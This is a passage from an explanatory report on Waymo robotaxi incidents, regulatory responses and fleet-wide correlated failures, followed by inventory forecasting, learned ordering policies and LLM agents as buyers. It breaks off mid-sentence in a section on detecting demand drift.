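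At least one of the later cases went wrong differently, after a person gave the car a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils. The car sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the car without driving it: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

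The car initially handled its uncertainty well by stopping and asking for help, but it then passed the bus because an agent gave it the wrong answer. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. This would add some waiting time but catch most errors of this kind, unless both agents misread the same poor image. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB's account is preliminary and leaves the probable cause of this and the other Austin cases open. NHTSA opened its own investigation in October 2025 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

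### A blackout and a fireworks night

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, Waymo cars stalled in the streets, and the company suspended its service that evening. Waymo said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm, and that the requests had come in faster than staff could answer them.

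Requesting remote help makes sense when a single car can't interpret a situation, but it works badly when the same condition affects every car at once. If 1,000 cars request help together and 12 agents need 30 seconds for each answer, the last car waits about 42 minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. The requirement to request help was therefore unsuitable for a blackout, and remote support had too little capacity for one. Waymo promised updates to let its cars cross junctions "more decisively", along with better emergency protocols, according to Reuters' *Waymo vows to improve emergency response protocols after San Francisco power outage* (2025). Cars that request help less often shorten the queue, but they will also act on more of their own mistakes, and Waymo would need evidence that the shorter waits justify that risk.

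The second large disruption came on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people watched fireworks on the waterfront. Waymo cars got stuck in traffic, blocked lanes and trapped shuttle buses carrying thousands of people home, according to the website News Anyway. Several cars ran out of battery and had to be towed, Silicon Canals reports. The cause is less clear than in December because human drivers were stuck too, and an investigator would have to separate the robotaxis that made the jam worse from those that were only caught in it. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood said he would ask three city departments how the cars had affected transit and emergency services that night.

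The approval rules don't cover either event well. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain sent the UN working group a paper on remote support in October 2026 that suggests possible new requirements for how a system performs when expected support doesn't arrive. Such a requirement would have applied directly to the blackout.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's longest-running problem of 2026 has been construction on freeways. The dates below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and those for November come from The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* and other press reports.

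| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures for spotting closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | New restrictions, a recall of 3,871 cars, and new software in all of them by 29 June |
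| 5 November | Three cars entered a closed construction area on US 101 near Burlingame | See next row |
| 6 November | One car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 | On 11 November California barred driverless Waymos from all its freeways, and Waymo suspended driverless freeway trips elsewhere |

According to the recall report, the cars in May didn't recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The cause could therefore be a perception problem, a planning problem in which the car recognises the zone but steers in to avoid something it rates as worse, or both. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote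 agents more ways to help. Slowing down seems the most useful of these measures, because the car can do it without being certain that it is in a construction zone.

These corrections still weren't enough, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) stresses that the November incidents happened after them. Each fix seems to have been closely tailored to the previous incident. After cars missed signs at ramps in Phoenix, Waymo worked on freeway closures, but a month later cars were driving between cones from the next lane. According to Nusca, freeway rides returned only gradually from late July, so the second set of corrections had been in passenger service for little more than three months before the November incidents.

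On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, the software could detect possible flooding and slow the car without stopping it. While Waymo worked on a remedy, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, in effect shrinking the operational design domain. These restrictions are quick to impose and don't require new driving capabilities, but they depend on someone knowing in time where the water is.

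### NHTSA's letter on emergency scenes

In a letter to all developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, reported a "clear pattern" of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke, flashing lights and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). He called this a "functional insufficiency" and said emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases".

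The term comes from ISO 21448. If emergency scenes are ordinary, they belong among the known hazardous scenarios, and the developer has to reduce the risk before release. Otherwise, a developer could treat a blocked fire engine as a software anomaly, or as one of the unknown scenarios whose number it can only estimate. In its letter, the agency asked for meetings by the end of July and mentioned enforcement, but it set no performance figure. According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), it isn't clear how the agency would punish a company.

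Nineteen months earlier, the testing company TÜV SÜD had confirmed that Waymo's programme for first responders met industry standards for emergency protocols, according to Waymo (2024). Both findings can be true, because a company may have sound procedures for training fire crews and answering their calls while its cars fail to recognise a flare.

Developers have made little public since then about how they'll fix the problem. When San Diego's council asked for more safeguards in September, a Waymo manager replied that the company had trained nearly 300 local first responders, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026). That training helps firefighters deal with a stuck car, but it doesn't help the car stay out of their way. Waymo responded more directly in November, after a collision involving an officer who was directing traffic.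 It updated how its cars respond to hand signals and other manual commands, and filed a recall for the update, as Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports. When Waymo filed a second recall, for cars driving into closed freeway lanes, it had not finished a remedy.

The federal government has several longer projects under way. NHTSA's planned guidance may include chapters on emergency responders, work zones and remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), the agency has also begun work on a national performance standard, with a three-year, $5 million partnership, and members of Congress have introduced a bill that would require emergency hotlines and enforceable performance standards.

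### What San Francisco and California want to see

In a letter to California's transportation secretary, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, proposed that robotaxi companies demonstrate before large-scale deployment that they can quickly clear disabled cars from traffic lanes, reroute during emergencies, share live data with local agencies, and withstand surges in traffic and demand. He had to ask the state because he has little legal authority over the vehicles. Waymo replied that it appreciated his input and had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup matches.

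California had already tightened its rules in April. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Such an order should work for a fire on one street, but on a night like 4 July, a car surrounded by traffic can't leave in two minutes, so the fleet would have to stay away beforehand.

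Before Waymo's driverless cars can return to the freeways, the DMV wants evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV will then review the corrections. Waymo may keep testing with specialists behind the wheel, and most of the evidence will probably come from those tests.

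The DMV hasn't published how much evidence would be convincing, but the arithmetic for deaths applies here too. If cars used to enter one closure in 200, Waymo would need about 600 independent closures without an entry to show, with 95% confidence, that the new rate is lower. Three cars passing the same cones on the same night count as little more than one independent test. So it matters whether the three cars near Burlingame were one incident, as the DMV describes them, or entered on separate occasions, as Engadget reports.

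The Streetsblog USA column *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) calls for defined limits on what a remote helper may authorise, with a log of each decision. The official demands mostly lack these measures, and the Austin agent's "No" is a good reason to adopt them.

### When the whole fleet fails together

Risk estimates usually treat cars as independent, meaning that trouble with one doesn't make trouble with the others more likely. But robotaxis share software, maps, remote agents and often weather. For example, two hypothetical cities could each have 1,000 robotaxis. In the first, each car has a 0.1% chance of stalling on any given day, independently of the others. In the second, cars stall only during a blackout, which happens on one day in 1,000 and stalls all of them.

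Both cities average one stalled car a day, so a table of stalls per million miles would show no difference between them. But the chance of even ten stalls on one day is about one in nine million in the first city, while the chance of 1,000 stalls on one day is one in 1,000 in the second. The harm also grows faster than the number of stalled cars. An ambulance can drive around one stalled robotaxi, but fifty within a few blocks may block every route.

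Correlation also reduces what a large fleet can teach its developer. If n cars each fail with probability p and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of the number of failures is

np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 cars and a correlation of only 0.01, the last factor is about 11. The fleet then provides as much information about its failure rate as about 91 independent cars would, and a confidence interval that ignores the correlation is about a third as wide as it should be. Adding cars hardly helps with events that hit a whole city. If a service has run for 500 days without a blackout, its operator can conclude only that the daily chance of one is below 3/500, or roughly two a year, whether the fleet has ten cars or ten thousand.

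One car's problem can also spread to others. In April 2024 a Waymo pulled over into a coned-off area beside a San Francisco freeway ramp, and other vehicles followed it in, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). Six Waymos ended up there. The first couldn't reroute because the only other way out was the freeway, where the company still required a human driver. Its stop was out of the traffic lane and looked safe for a single car.

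The developer's safety case therefore has to address shared causes of failure separately. The developer can list what its cars have in common, estimate how often each item fails, and test what happens when all the cars react at once. It can also release software to a small part of the fleet first, so that a fault like the one with the school buses reaches 100 cars before it reaches 3,000.

### From the road back to the safety case

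A safety performance indicator is a quantity that a developer measures in service to check whether a safety claim still holds. For the claim "the car stays stopped for a school bus with flashing lights", the obvious indicator is the number of illegal passings per 1,000 encounters with such buses. The safety case should state in advance the value at which the claim counts as broken, who then decides what to do, and what the cars do until that decision is made.

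Waymo's school-bus case shows why interim operating limits matter. Its monitoring worked, but 44 days passed between the first known event and the first corrected car. Finding a cause and validating a fix takes time, and rushing a release has risks. An operating limit can take effect much sooner. Until the fix was ready, Waymo could have kept its cars off school bus routes during the hours when children travel, though it would have provided fewer rides.

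After an incident, the developer must also work out which part of the safety argument failed. If the prediction update caused the incident, the tests for new releases need more scenarios that combine waiting for a bus with other rules. The 12 January case contradicts a separate assumption, that remote agents answer correctly. That assumption needs its own indicator, such as the share of answers that a second agent would change. Reopening the hazard analysis takes longer than correcting the behaviour in the last video, but it's the step most likely to catch the next variant. After Phoenix, a team that considered every way into a closed lane, not only the ramps, might have thought of the gap between two cones.

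### What near-miss indicators miss

Severe events are rare, so regulators want indicators that change before anyone is hurt. The European Commission presented a test of some such indicators to the UN working group in October 2026, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The Commission distinguished lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, from leading ones, such as near misses. The test used SHRP2, a large set of recordings of ordinary American drivers in their own cars, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle in front, separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, reached 0.832.

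A result of 0.883 is respectable for such a simple measurement, since 0.5 would be no better than guessing. If the scores for crashes and normal driving were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of normal driving would catch about half of the crashes. If one stretch in 100,000 contained a crash, only about one in 9,700 stretches flagged at that threshold would contain one. The indicator is therefore of little use for judging a single moment, but it could be useful across a fleet, where a rise in the share of flagged stretches after a software release would be a reason to investigate.

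The result may not carry over to robotaxis, for two reasons. First, the recordings show human drivers, who crash for different reasons than robotaxis do, such as looking at a phone. Second, a robotaxi that calculates headway from its own list of detected objects won't record a near miss with a person it never detected, so somebody has to check the indicator against recordings that don't depend on the car's perception.

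Even a perfect measurement of headway would have missed most of the failures in this section. A car stalled at a dark junction isn't closing in on anything, so its time to collision is infinite. A car passing a school bus may have a clear lane ahead, and a Waymo alone in a closed freeway lane has ample headway until it reaches the workers. Detecting these cases takes indicators specific to each hazard, such as entries into closed lanes per 1,000 closures, minutes spent blocking a lane, or the longest wait for a remote agent. Someone has to anticipate a hazard before anyone can measure it, and a developer may see no reason to track waits for remote agents until the first blackout.

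## How does a supply chain turn an uncertain forecast into an order?

A planner who orders goods has to balance the cost of ordering too little against the cost of ordering too much. In the simplest version of the problem, a newsvendor buys papers in the morning, can't reorder during the day and can't sell the leftovers the next day.

### The newsvendor rule

Let b be the cost of each unit short, usually the lost profit, and h the cost of each unit left over. If the vendor orders q and demand is y, the cost is

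h·max(q − y, 0) + b·max(y − q, 0).

Now consider adding one more unit to an order of q. It costs h if demand is at most q, because nobody buys it, and saves b if demand is higher. Write F(q) for the probability that demand is at most q. The extra unit is worth buying as long as

b(1 − F(q)) > hF(q), or F(q) < b/(b + h).

The best order is therefore the b/(b + h) quantile of demand. With b = 9 and h = 1, this is the 90% quantile. For normal demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the vendor should order 100 + 1.28 × 20, or about 126, which gives a service level of 90%. Ordering the mean forecast of 100 would cost about 80 per period on average, compared with 35 for the best order.

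Small ordering mistakes add little cost. Ordering 120 instead of 126, for example, results in an average cost of only about 37. Changes in demand add more. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026) point out in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* that a vendor who relies on old data orders too little once demand has risen. If mean demand rises to 120 and the vendor still orders 126, the service level drops to 62% and the average cost rises to 59.

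The shape of the distribution matters less here than it did for collision limits. The heavy-tailed t distribution from the braking example, with the same standard deviation, would give an order of 119 units instead of 126. It requires more stock only at very high service levels, for example 167 units instead of 152 at 99.5%.

Firms often don't know b and h. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost of shortages is hard to determine at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba because it can't observe the sales lost during a stockout. Like JD.com, Alibaba instead balances the share of days that end in a stockout against the number of days' stock it holds. In one test, it treated a one-percentage-point drop in the stockout rate as worth about two days' stock.

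### Safety stock over a lead time

Most goods keep for longer than a newspaper, and most orders take time to arrive. Today's order has to cover demand until the next order can arrive, which means the lead time plus the interval between orders. If this comes to n weeks, the planner orders enough to bring the stock on hand and on order up to

S = (forecast demand over n weeks) + zσ√n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the weekly forecast error and z depends on the service level. The second term is the safety stock. With a lead time of three weeks and weekly orders, n is 4. A forecast of 100 a week, a σ of 20 and a z of 1.28 give a safety stock of 51 and a target of 451. A firm with 330 units on hand or on order would order 121.

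The formula assumes that forecasts are right on average, that the errors are normal and independent with a constant spread, and that the lead time is fixed. The errors are often not independent, because a forecaster who overlooks a new competitor will be wrong in the same direction every week. If the errors in any two weeks have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation over four weeks is 63 instead of 40, and the 51 units give a service level of 79%. *Beyond recency and magnitude* (Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring the cumulative error over the whole lead time.

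σ describes forecast errors and not demand itself. For instance, a shampoo might sell 50 bottles in a normal week and 250 in the one week in four when it is on promotion. Its weekly demand has a standard deviation of 87. But the firm plans the promotions, so its forecasts may be off by only about 20, and the safety stock needs to cover only that. A poor forecast can have the opposite effect. If demand varies at random with a standard deviation of 20 and the planner simply uses last week's sales as the forecast, the errors have a standard deviation of 28.

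Uncertain lead times add a further risk. If the lead time has a standard deviation of s weeks and weekly demand averages μ, the usual formula replaces σ√n with

√(nσ² + μ²s²).

With s = 1 in the example, this is 108 instead of 40, and the safety stock rises from 51 to 138. The increase is large because the firm must cover another 100 units of demand when a delivery comes a week late. The formula treats delays as independent of demand and still assumes a normal distribution, although many suppliers are usually on time and occasionally very late. Variable lead times matter more at some firms than at others. At the manufacturer that Fernández-Palacios and colleagues studied, lead times accounted for less than 4% of the total variance.

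### Forecasting a quantile directly

A planner can avoid the normal distribution by training a model to predict the required quantile. The training uses pinball loss, which for a quantile τ, a forecast q and actual demand y is

τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

For τ = 0.9 and a forecast of 126, a demand of 140 gives a pinball loss of 12.6 and a demand of 100 gives 2.6. Multiplying the loss by b + h gives the newsvendor's cost, so a model with a lower loss would also lower that cost.

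Pinball loss penalises absurdly high and absurdly low forecasts, which can go undetected if we check only how often demand stays below the forecast. For example, someone who predicts a million units in nine weeks out of ten and zero in the tenth would achieve about 90% coverage with useless forecasts.

The best-known comparison of quantile forecasts for retail is the M5 uncertainty competition of 2020, which used Walmart sales data. Teams predicted nine quantiles, from 0.5% to 99.5%, up to 28 days ahead for 42,840 series, ranging from one product in one store to total sales. The winning team used gradient-boosted trees, which are sequences of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. Machine learning also won the parallel competition for single-number forecasts. But no team had to place an order, and slow-moving products had little effect on the scores because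 the organisers weighted each series' pinball loss by revenue.

Newer work has tested forecasts together with the orders they lead to. *A Predict-then-Correct Loop Based on Few-Shot Continuous Contextual Bandit for Demand Forecasting* keeps an existing machine-learning forecast and adds a second model that corrects it using the last five or seven days of sales and data from similar products. On Walmart data and a beverage company's records, the correction reduced root-mean-square error by 9.5% on average. It also led to lower inventory costs than a standard ordering rule and two policies trained by reinforcement learning. The study scored single-number forecasts, so it doesn't show whether such corrections improve quantile forecasts.

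### Prediction intervals and slow-moving products

An 80% prediction interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, so its upper end is the order for a 90% service level. A planner who uses the upper end of a 95% interval aims for a 97.5% service level, perhaps without intending to. The interval also has to cover the whole period until the next delivery. In the earlier example, the upper limit for four weeks together is 451 units, but adding the limits for the separate weeks gives about 503, because it ignores that independent errors partly cancel. Demand exceeds the lower end of the 80% interval in nine periods out of ten, so a firm can safely commit to that quantity early, for example with a cheap but slow supplier.

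For slow-moving products, a correct interval can lead to an absurd decision. A spare part might sell once every ten weeks on average. If its sales follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events, the chance of no demand in a given week is e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, so the 90% quantile is zero. A firm that stocks to that quantile would meet its 90% target but never have the part when a customer wants it.

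One remedy is to set a target for the fill rate, the share of requested units that the firm supplies. The fill rate here would be 0%. Another remedy is to set h to only the cost of keeping an unsold part for a week, since the part can still be sold next week. If b is 100 times h, the newsvendor rule requires a 99% service level, and the firm should stock one part.

Coverage averaged across many products can also mislead a retailer. Suppose 80% of the intervals are for fast sellers, with 95% coverage, and 20% are for slow sellers, with 70%. The average is 90%, but slow sellers run out three times as often as planned. Conformal prediction has the same limitation, as the fog example showed, and setting a separate threshold for slow sellers would require enough data on them. *Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge* (2026) notes that even a full year may yield only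 a few hundred observations per item, and the spare part would sell only about five times in a year.

### Which past errors should count?

Planners estimate σ from past forecast errors, so they have to decide how far back to look. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues calculate that a firm needs about 188 ordering cycles, or three to four years of data, to estimate a 98% service level to within two percentage points. But forecasting changes over that time. In weekly forecasts from an unnamed consumer goods manufacturer, they found that only about 15% of products had similar error distributions for three years or more. For 61% of products, the errors became smaller on average and less spread out.

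Their method, published in July 2026, uses four years of errors, except those that distort the distribution. It leaves out each error in turn and calculates the Wasserstein distance between the distributions with and without it. It discards the error if this distance is unusually large compared with the distances for the product's other errors. The method can therefore keep a large error if others of similar size surround it, but removes an isolated one.

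The team calculated safety stocks for 153 products using forecast errors from 2021 to 2024, then simulated ordering against actual demand in 2025. The table gives the results, some of them calculated from the published differences.

| Errors used | Average stock compared with the new method | Fill rate | Average stockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | – | 98.1% | 7.1 days |
| Last year only, the firm's own practice | +0.2% | 98.3% | 6.5 days |
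| Four years, without statistical outliers | +5.1% | 98.4% | 5.9 days |
| Four years, recent errors weighted strongly | +17.5% | 98.9% | 4.0 days |
| All four years | +19.0% | 99.0% | 3.8 days |
| Four years, recent errors weighted slightly | +22.6% | 98.2% | 6.9 days |

Fernández-Palacios and colleagues report that their method reduces stock by 5.1% to 22.6%. These percentages are how much more stock the other four-year methods hold, so the reductions are about 5% to 18%. Some of the reduction comes from worse service. The new method leaves 1.9% of demand unfilled, compared with about 1% when all four years are used, and its stockouts last about twice as long. All the methods meet the firm's 98% target for the fill rate, but a fairer test would compare their stock at the same fill rate. The clearest success is against the method in the last row, where the new method needs 18% less stock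 for almost the same service.

The firm's own practice of using only last year's errors does just as well, with no significant difference on any measure. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues reasonably argue that a single year is statistically fragile, but one simulated year can't show whether their method would be more reliable over time. Discarding isolated errors is also risky, because although some may be forecasting mistakes that the firm has since corrected, others may be rare events that will happen again in another form. In 2025, a successful promotion that the forecasts didn't include caused large errors for two of the products.

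### Learning the order instead of the forecast

All these methods keep the forecast separate from the order. End-to-end models produce the order directly and can train on its cost. Their supporters object that ordinary forecasting models learn to reduce forecast errors rather than costs, and that small errors can grow when another program turns the forecast into an order.

Retailers can train such policies fairly easily because a simulator can replay last year's demand and calculate what any series of orders would have cost. Recorded traffic is less useful for training driving policies because other drivers would have reacted to a different manoeuvre. The retail simulations are less reliable for days when stock ran out, because sales records don't include the demand that went unmet. Alibaba estimates this missing demand from the time of day when a product sold out.

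Alibaba's policy combines a neural network with a rule from inventory theory. The network sets a target for total stock, and the order is the target minus the stock on hand and on order. The target is a weighted sum of recent and longer-term sales, near and distant forecasts, and a constant, so a planner can check it against sales. In a test on 5,000 products, the same learning algorithm without this structure had a 10 percentage point higher share of days with stockouts and kept goods in stock six days longer. *VC Theory for Inventory Policies* (2024) studies a similar restriction, which limits learned policies to target levels and reorder points that are optimal under certain conditions.

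Published trials at three retailers compare learned policies with the systems the policies were meant to replace. *ORPR* covers JD.com, and *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) covers a large, unnamed online retailer.

| Trial | Comparison | Stock | Availability or sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, July 2024 | 10% of imported products against the rest, before and after | 9.5 days less | Stockout rate 0.83 points lower |
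| Alibaba, April 2025 | Actual results against a simulation of the old policies | 1 day less for imports, 2 for domestic products | No noticeable difference |
| JD.com, September 2025 | 331 products against similar ones, adjusted for the previous year | 4.1 days less | 0.47 points more days in stock |
| Unnamed retailer, first trial | A/B test against a target-stock rule | 15.2% less | No clear change in sales |
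| Unnamed retailer, second and third trials | A/B tests against the same kind of rule | 11.1% and 3.3% more | Sales 3.4% and 1.8% higher |

Alibaba's first result is weak evidence, although it looks the most impressive, because the company chose products that were doing badly, and these tend to improve even without a new policy. The April comparison avoids this problem but depends on how well the simulation reproduces the old policies. Alibaba estimates that the rollout reduced stock by 350 million yuan, or 7%, and saves 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs. By October 2025, the policy controlled every combination of product and warehouse that Alibaba manages on its Tmall platform, more than one million in total.

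At JD.com, managers also chose the products, and the team then looked for similar ones as a comparison group. In September 2025, the share of days in stock was 2.29 percentage points higher for products under the new policy than for the comparison group. Adjusting for the previous year reduced the gain to 0.47 points, which implies that most of the difference predated the policy. The trial lasted 30 days, and *ORPR* gives no confidence intervals.

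In JD.com's earlier offline test, all the methods used the same demand forecasts. The learned policy's total cost was about 10% below the existing system's, and that of a simple two-step method that assumed a gamma distribution for demand was 7% below. This suggests that more than two-thirds of the saving didn't require an end-to-end model. Using the 85% quantile of demand directly as the order led to costs 45% above the existing system's. A quantile forecast doesn't give the right order if it covers the wrong period or if the chosen quantile doesn't match the costs.

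The A/B tests have the strongest design, since such tests normally assign products at random. They show modest gains in the retailer's measure of reward in the second and third trials (3.5% and 2.7%) and none in the first. The policy in the first trial was trained on a simulator that modelled only lead times. The later policies were trained on one that also modelled how much of an order arrives over time, and it predicted changes in stock levels better. Xie and colleagues similarly warn that a policy trained with fixed lead times may hold too little stock when actual lead times vary a lot.

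Like perception models, learned policies have trouble with rare events. JD.com's policy ordered too cautiously before a major promotion because most of its training data came from ordinary weeks. The company then trained it further on a small set of experts' decisions. In a simulation of the promotion, total cost was 11.2% below the existing system's with this extra training and 9.9% below without it.

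Comparisons with reinforcement learning also depend on how carefully researchers tune it. At Alibaba, one training attempt took about 24 hours, and results varied greatly with the settings. The two reinforcement-learning policies that performed worse than predict-then-correct might have done better with more tuning.

### Language models as buyers

Researchers have also started to let large language models, the systems behind chatbots, place orders. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared them with a standard ordering rule in 1,320 simulated cases, each with one product. Some cases included sudden changes in demand, late deliveries or orders that never arrived. On a scale where higher is better, the rule scored 0.445 and the model Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494. When the model received the rule's recommendation and could override it, the score rose to 0.538.

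The model detected lost orders and changes in demand, and it identified swimwear as seasonal without any sales data. However, it sometimes mistook random variation for a change, and it had difficulty tracking orders in transit. The rule is also a fairly weak baseline because it has no method for detecting changes in demand. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that statistical tests could be added to it.

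In a classroom experiment with 69 people and three cases, participants who saw the model's advice and reasoning before deciding scored 0.534. Participants who saw only the rule's advice scored 0.466, and the model working with the rule scored 0.482 on the same cases. People helped most when they noticed something the model had missed, such as a lost order. When they could only give the model general guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464, so this form of human oversight had no benefit.

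The models did worse on a more realistic task. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), five models each ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. The models chose products, set prices, ordered stock that arrived three days later and paid for every visit to refill a machine. Four of the five made less money than a rule-based system. They had trouble managing the stock they had committed to and turning feedback into better ordering rules.

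The simulator uses sales records from 99 real machines, and its total sales for a later test period were within 0.7% of the actual figure. Its weekly predictions for individual machines were off by 47% on average, and Shi and colleagues did not check how customers respond to prices. The result is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not predict how these models would perform in a real business. For now, the evidence supports having a rule calculate the order, a language model suggest changes, and a person decide on the large ones.

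## What protects a supply chain when demand shifts or a supplier fails?

Every ordering rule, learned or not, uses past demand to predict future demand. The newsvendor's order of 126 (125.6 before rounding) suited normally distributed demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and met that demand in 90% of periods. If the mean rises to 130 and the vendor doesn't notice, the same order meets demand in only about 41% of periods, and the average cost per period rises from 35 to 99.

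Ordinary forecast errors go both ways and average out, so a modest safety stock can absorb them. A shift in demand pushes the errors in one direction and uses up the safety stock in most periods. The vendor can distinguish the two by averaging recent errors. Over four periods, the average of ordinary errors has a standard deviation of 20/√4 = 10, so an average error of 30 almost certainly means a shift. A rise of only 5 units would take 144 periods to stand out as clearly, or nearly three years of weekly orders. Missing such a small rise increases the average cost only from 35 to 36.

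### How badly forecasts have failed

Retailers' own forecasts would be the best evidence, but by September 2021 Fildes, Kolassa and Ma had found no published study of how COVID-19 affected forecasting at a single retailer (*Post-script*). They suspected that retailers' forecasters had been too busy to work with academics. Most of the measurements come from neighbouring fields.

*The Accuracy of Predictive Analytics in Forecasting Emergency Department Volume* compared four forecasting methods at four hospital sites. The average error was 3.9% in the 23 months before the pandemic, 15.2% in the 25 months during it, and 6.5% in the 14 months after it. In northern Italy, the grid operator's error in forecasting electricity demand rose to about four times its normal level, according to *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021).

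The effect was milder in the United States. *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (2021) found that forecast errors shrank in most electricity markets after April 2020, and forecasts in July seemed more accurate than a year earlier. But these forecasters predict one day ahead and soon see the actual demand. A retailer who orders weeks ahead can't correct a forecast so quickly. *Forecast reconciliation for vaccine supply chain optimization* (2023), which studied an actual supply chain, found a statistically significant loss of accuracy after the pandemic began, even though the models had more training data by then. The most detailed series had the largest errors.

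New tariffs in 2025 led forecasters to a different mistake, which was to underestimate growth. In August, economists at the World Trade Organization (WTO) expected world goods trade to grow by 0.9% that year, and in October they raised the forecast to 2.4%. Trade actually grew by 4.6%, according to eTrade for all (2026). Importers had brought purchases forward to avoid the tariffs, and the WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) attributes almost half of the growth to AI-related investment. These figures are global, but individual firms face the same problem when they retrain their models, because early orders look like growth and the gap that follows looks like a collapse.

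Newer forecasting models don't necessarily cope better. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared forecasts for 101 economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, including some from foundation models, which learn from many kinds of time series and then forecast new ones without further training. From November 2025 onwards, Google's foundation model TimesFM-3 had an average error 19% higher than AutoARIMA, a classical statistical method. Over the whole period, a few series raised TimesFM-3's average error because it extended recent movements, such as the 2024 interest rate cuts, far beyond what followed.

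Models also differ in how long they take to recover. *SynForecast* (2026) added a sudden jump of about three standard deviations to simulated monthly data. AutoETS, a classical method that uses the whole history, forecast well once it had six months of data after the jump. NHITS, a neural network that was given only the last 18 months, forecast poorly whenever those months included the jump. *Position* (2026) proposes ranking models by how many observations they need to regain their earlier accuracy. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) argues that benchmarks should report both a model's error and the conditions under which the model fails.

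### Why sales records mislead after a stockout

Because sales records leave out unmet demand, a firm that retrains its model on them may keep ordering too little. In the example, demand now averages 130, but the vendor can't sell more than 126, so recorded sales average about 120, with a standard deviation of 10. A model retrained on those sales would recommend an order of about 133, when the right order is 156. If the vendor keeps retraining on sales since the last change to its order, the order rises to 140 and then 145 but levels off near 151, where the service level is about 85%. The vendor would notice the shortfall only by counting the periods in which it sold out.

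Leaving out those periods makes the bias worse, because demand in the remaining ones averaged only 111 units. Fildes and colleagues recommend marking zero sales during closures and stockouts as invalid, along with the panic buying that came before. This is right for the zeros, which contain no information about demand. But if the vendor sold all 126 units in a period, demand was at least 126, and statistical methods for censored data can use that information.

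*Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (2023) suggests estimating demand from the rate of sales. If a shop sells 126 units in the first seven of its ten opening hours, and customers arrive at a steady rate, demand for the day was about 180 units. Alibaba uses the same idea to estimate demand from when a product sells out.

Whether a forecast should account for limited supply depends on the decision it supports. In a simulation of an accommodation market, *Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets* (2026) trained a model while rooms were plentiful and then restricted supply. The model kept predicting about 50 bookings when only 35 to 40 were possible, and adding supply data reduced the error by about 60%. A platform predicting its revenue needs the lower number, but a retailer deciding how much to order needs to know what demand would be without the supply limit,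 which here was about 50.

Planners must also decide how much data from a crisis to use for training. During the pandemic, promotions on olive oil had huge effects that were unlikely to recur, but Fildes and colleagues expected demand for face masks to remain higher. They suggest adding variables that mark each phase of the crisis, so that the model can estimate temporary effects separately. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* advises dividing the history into periods before, during and after the panic buying, then choosing how much of each to use. A planner in the middle of a crisis cannot use either approach to determine which changes will last.

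### Detecting drift and retraining

Alam and colleagues designed DriftGuard to detect changes in demand, find the cause and retrain the affected models. It has four detectors:

- a check of whether recent forecast errors exceed those of a stable period;
- statistical tests for changes in the inputs, such as prices and promotions;
- an autoencoder that has learned the normal pattern of forecast errors;
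- a cumulative sum of errors, which reveals a persistent bias.

The cumulative sum follows the rule

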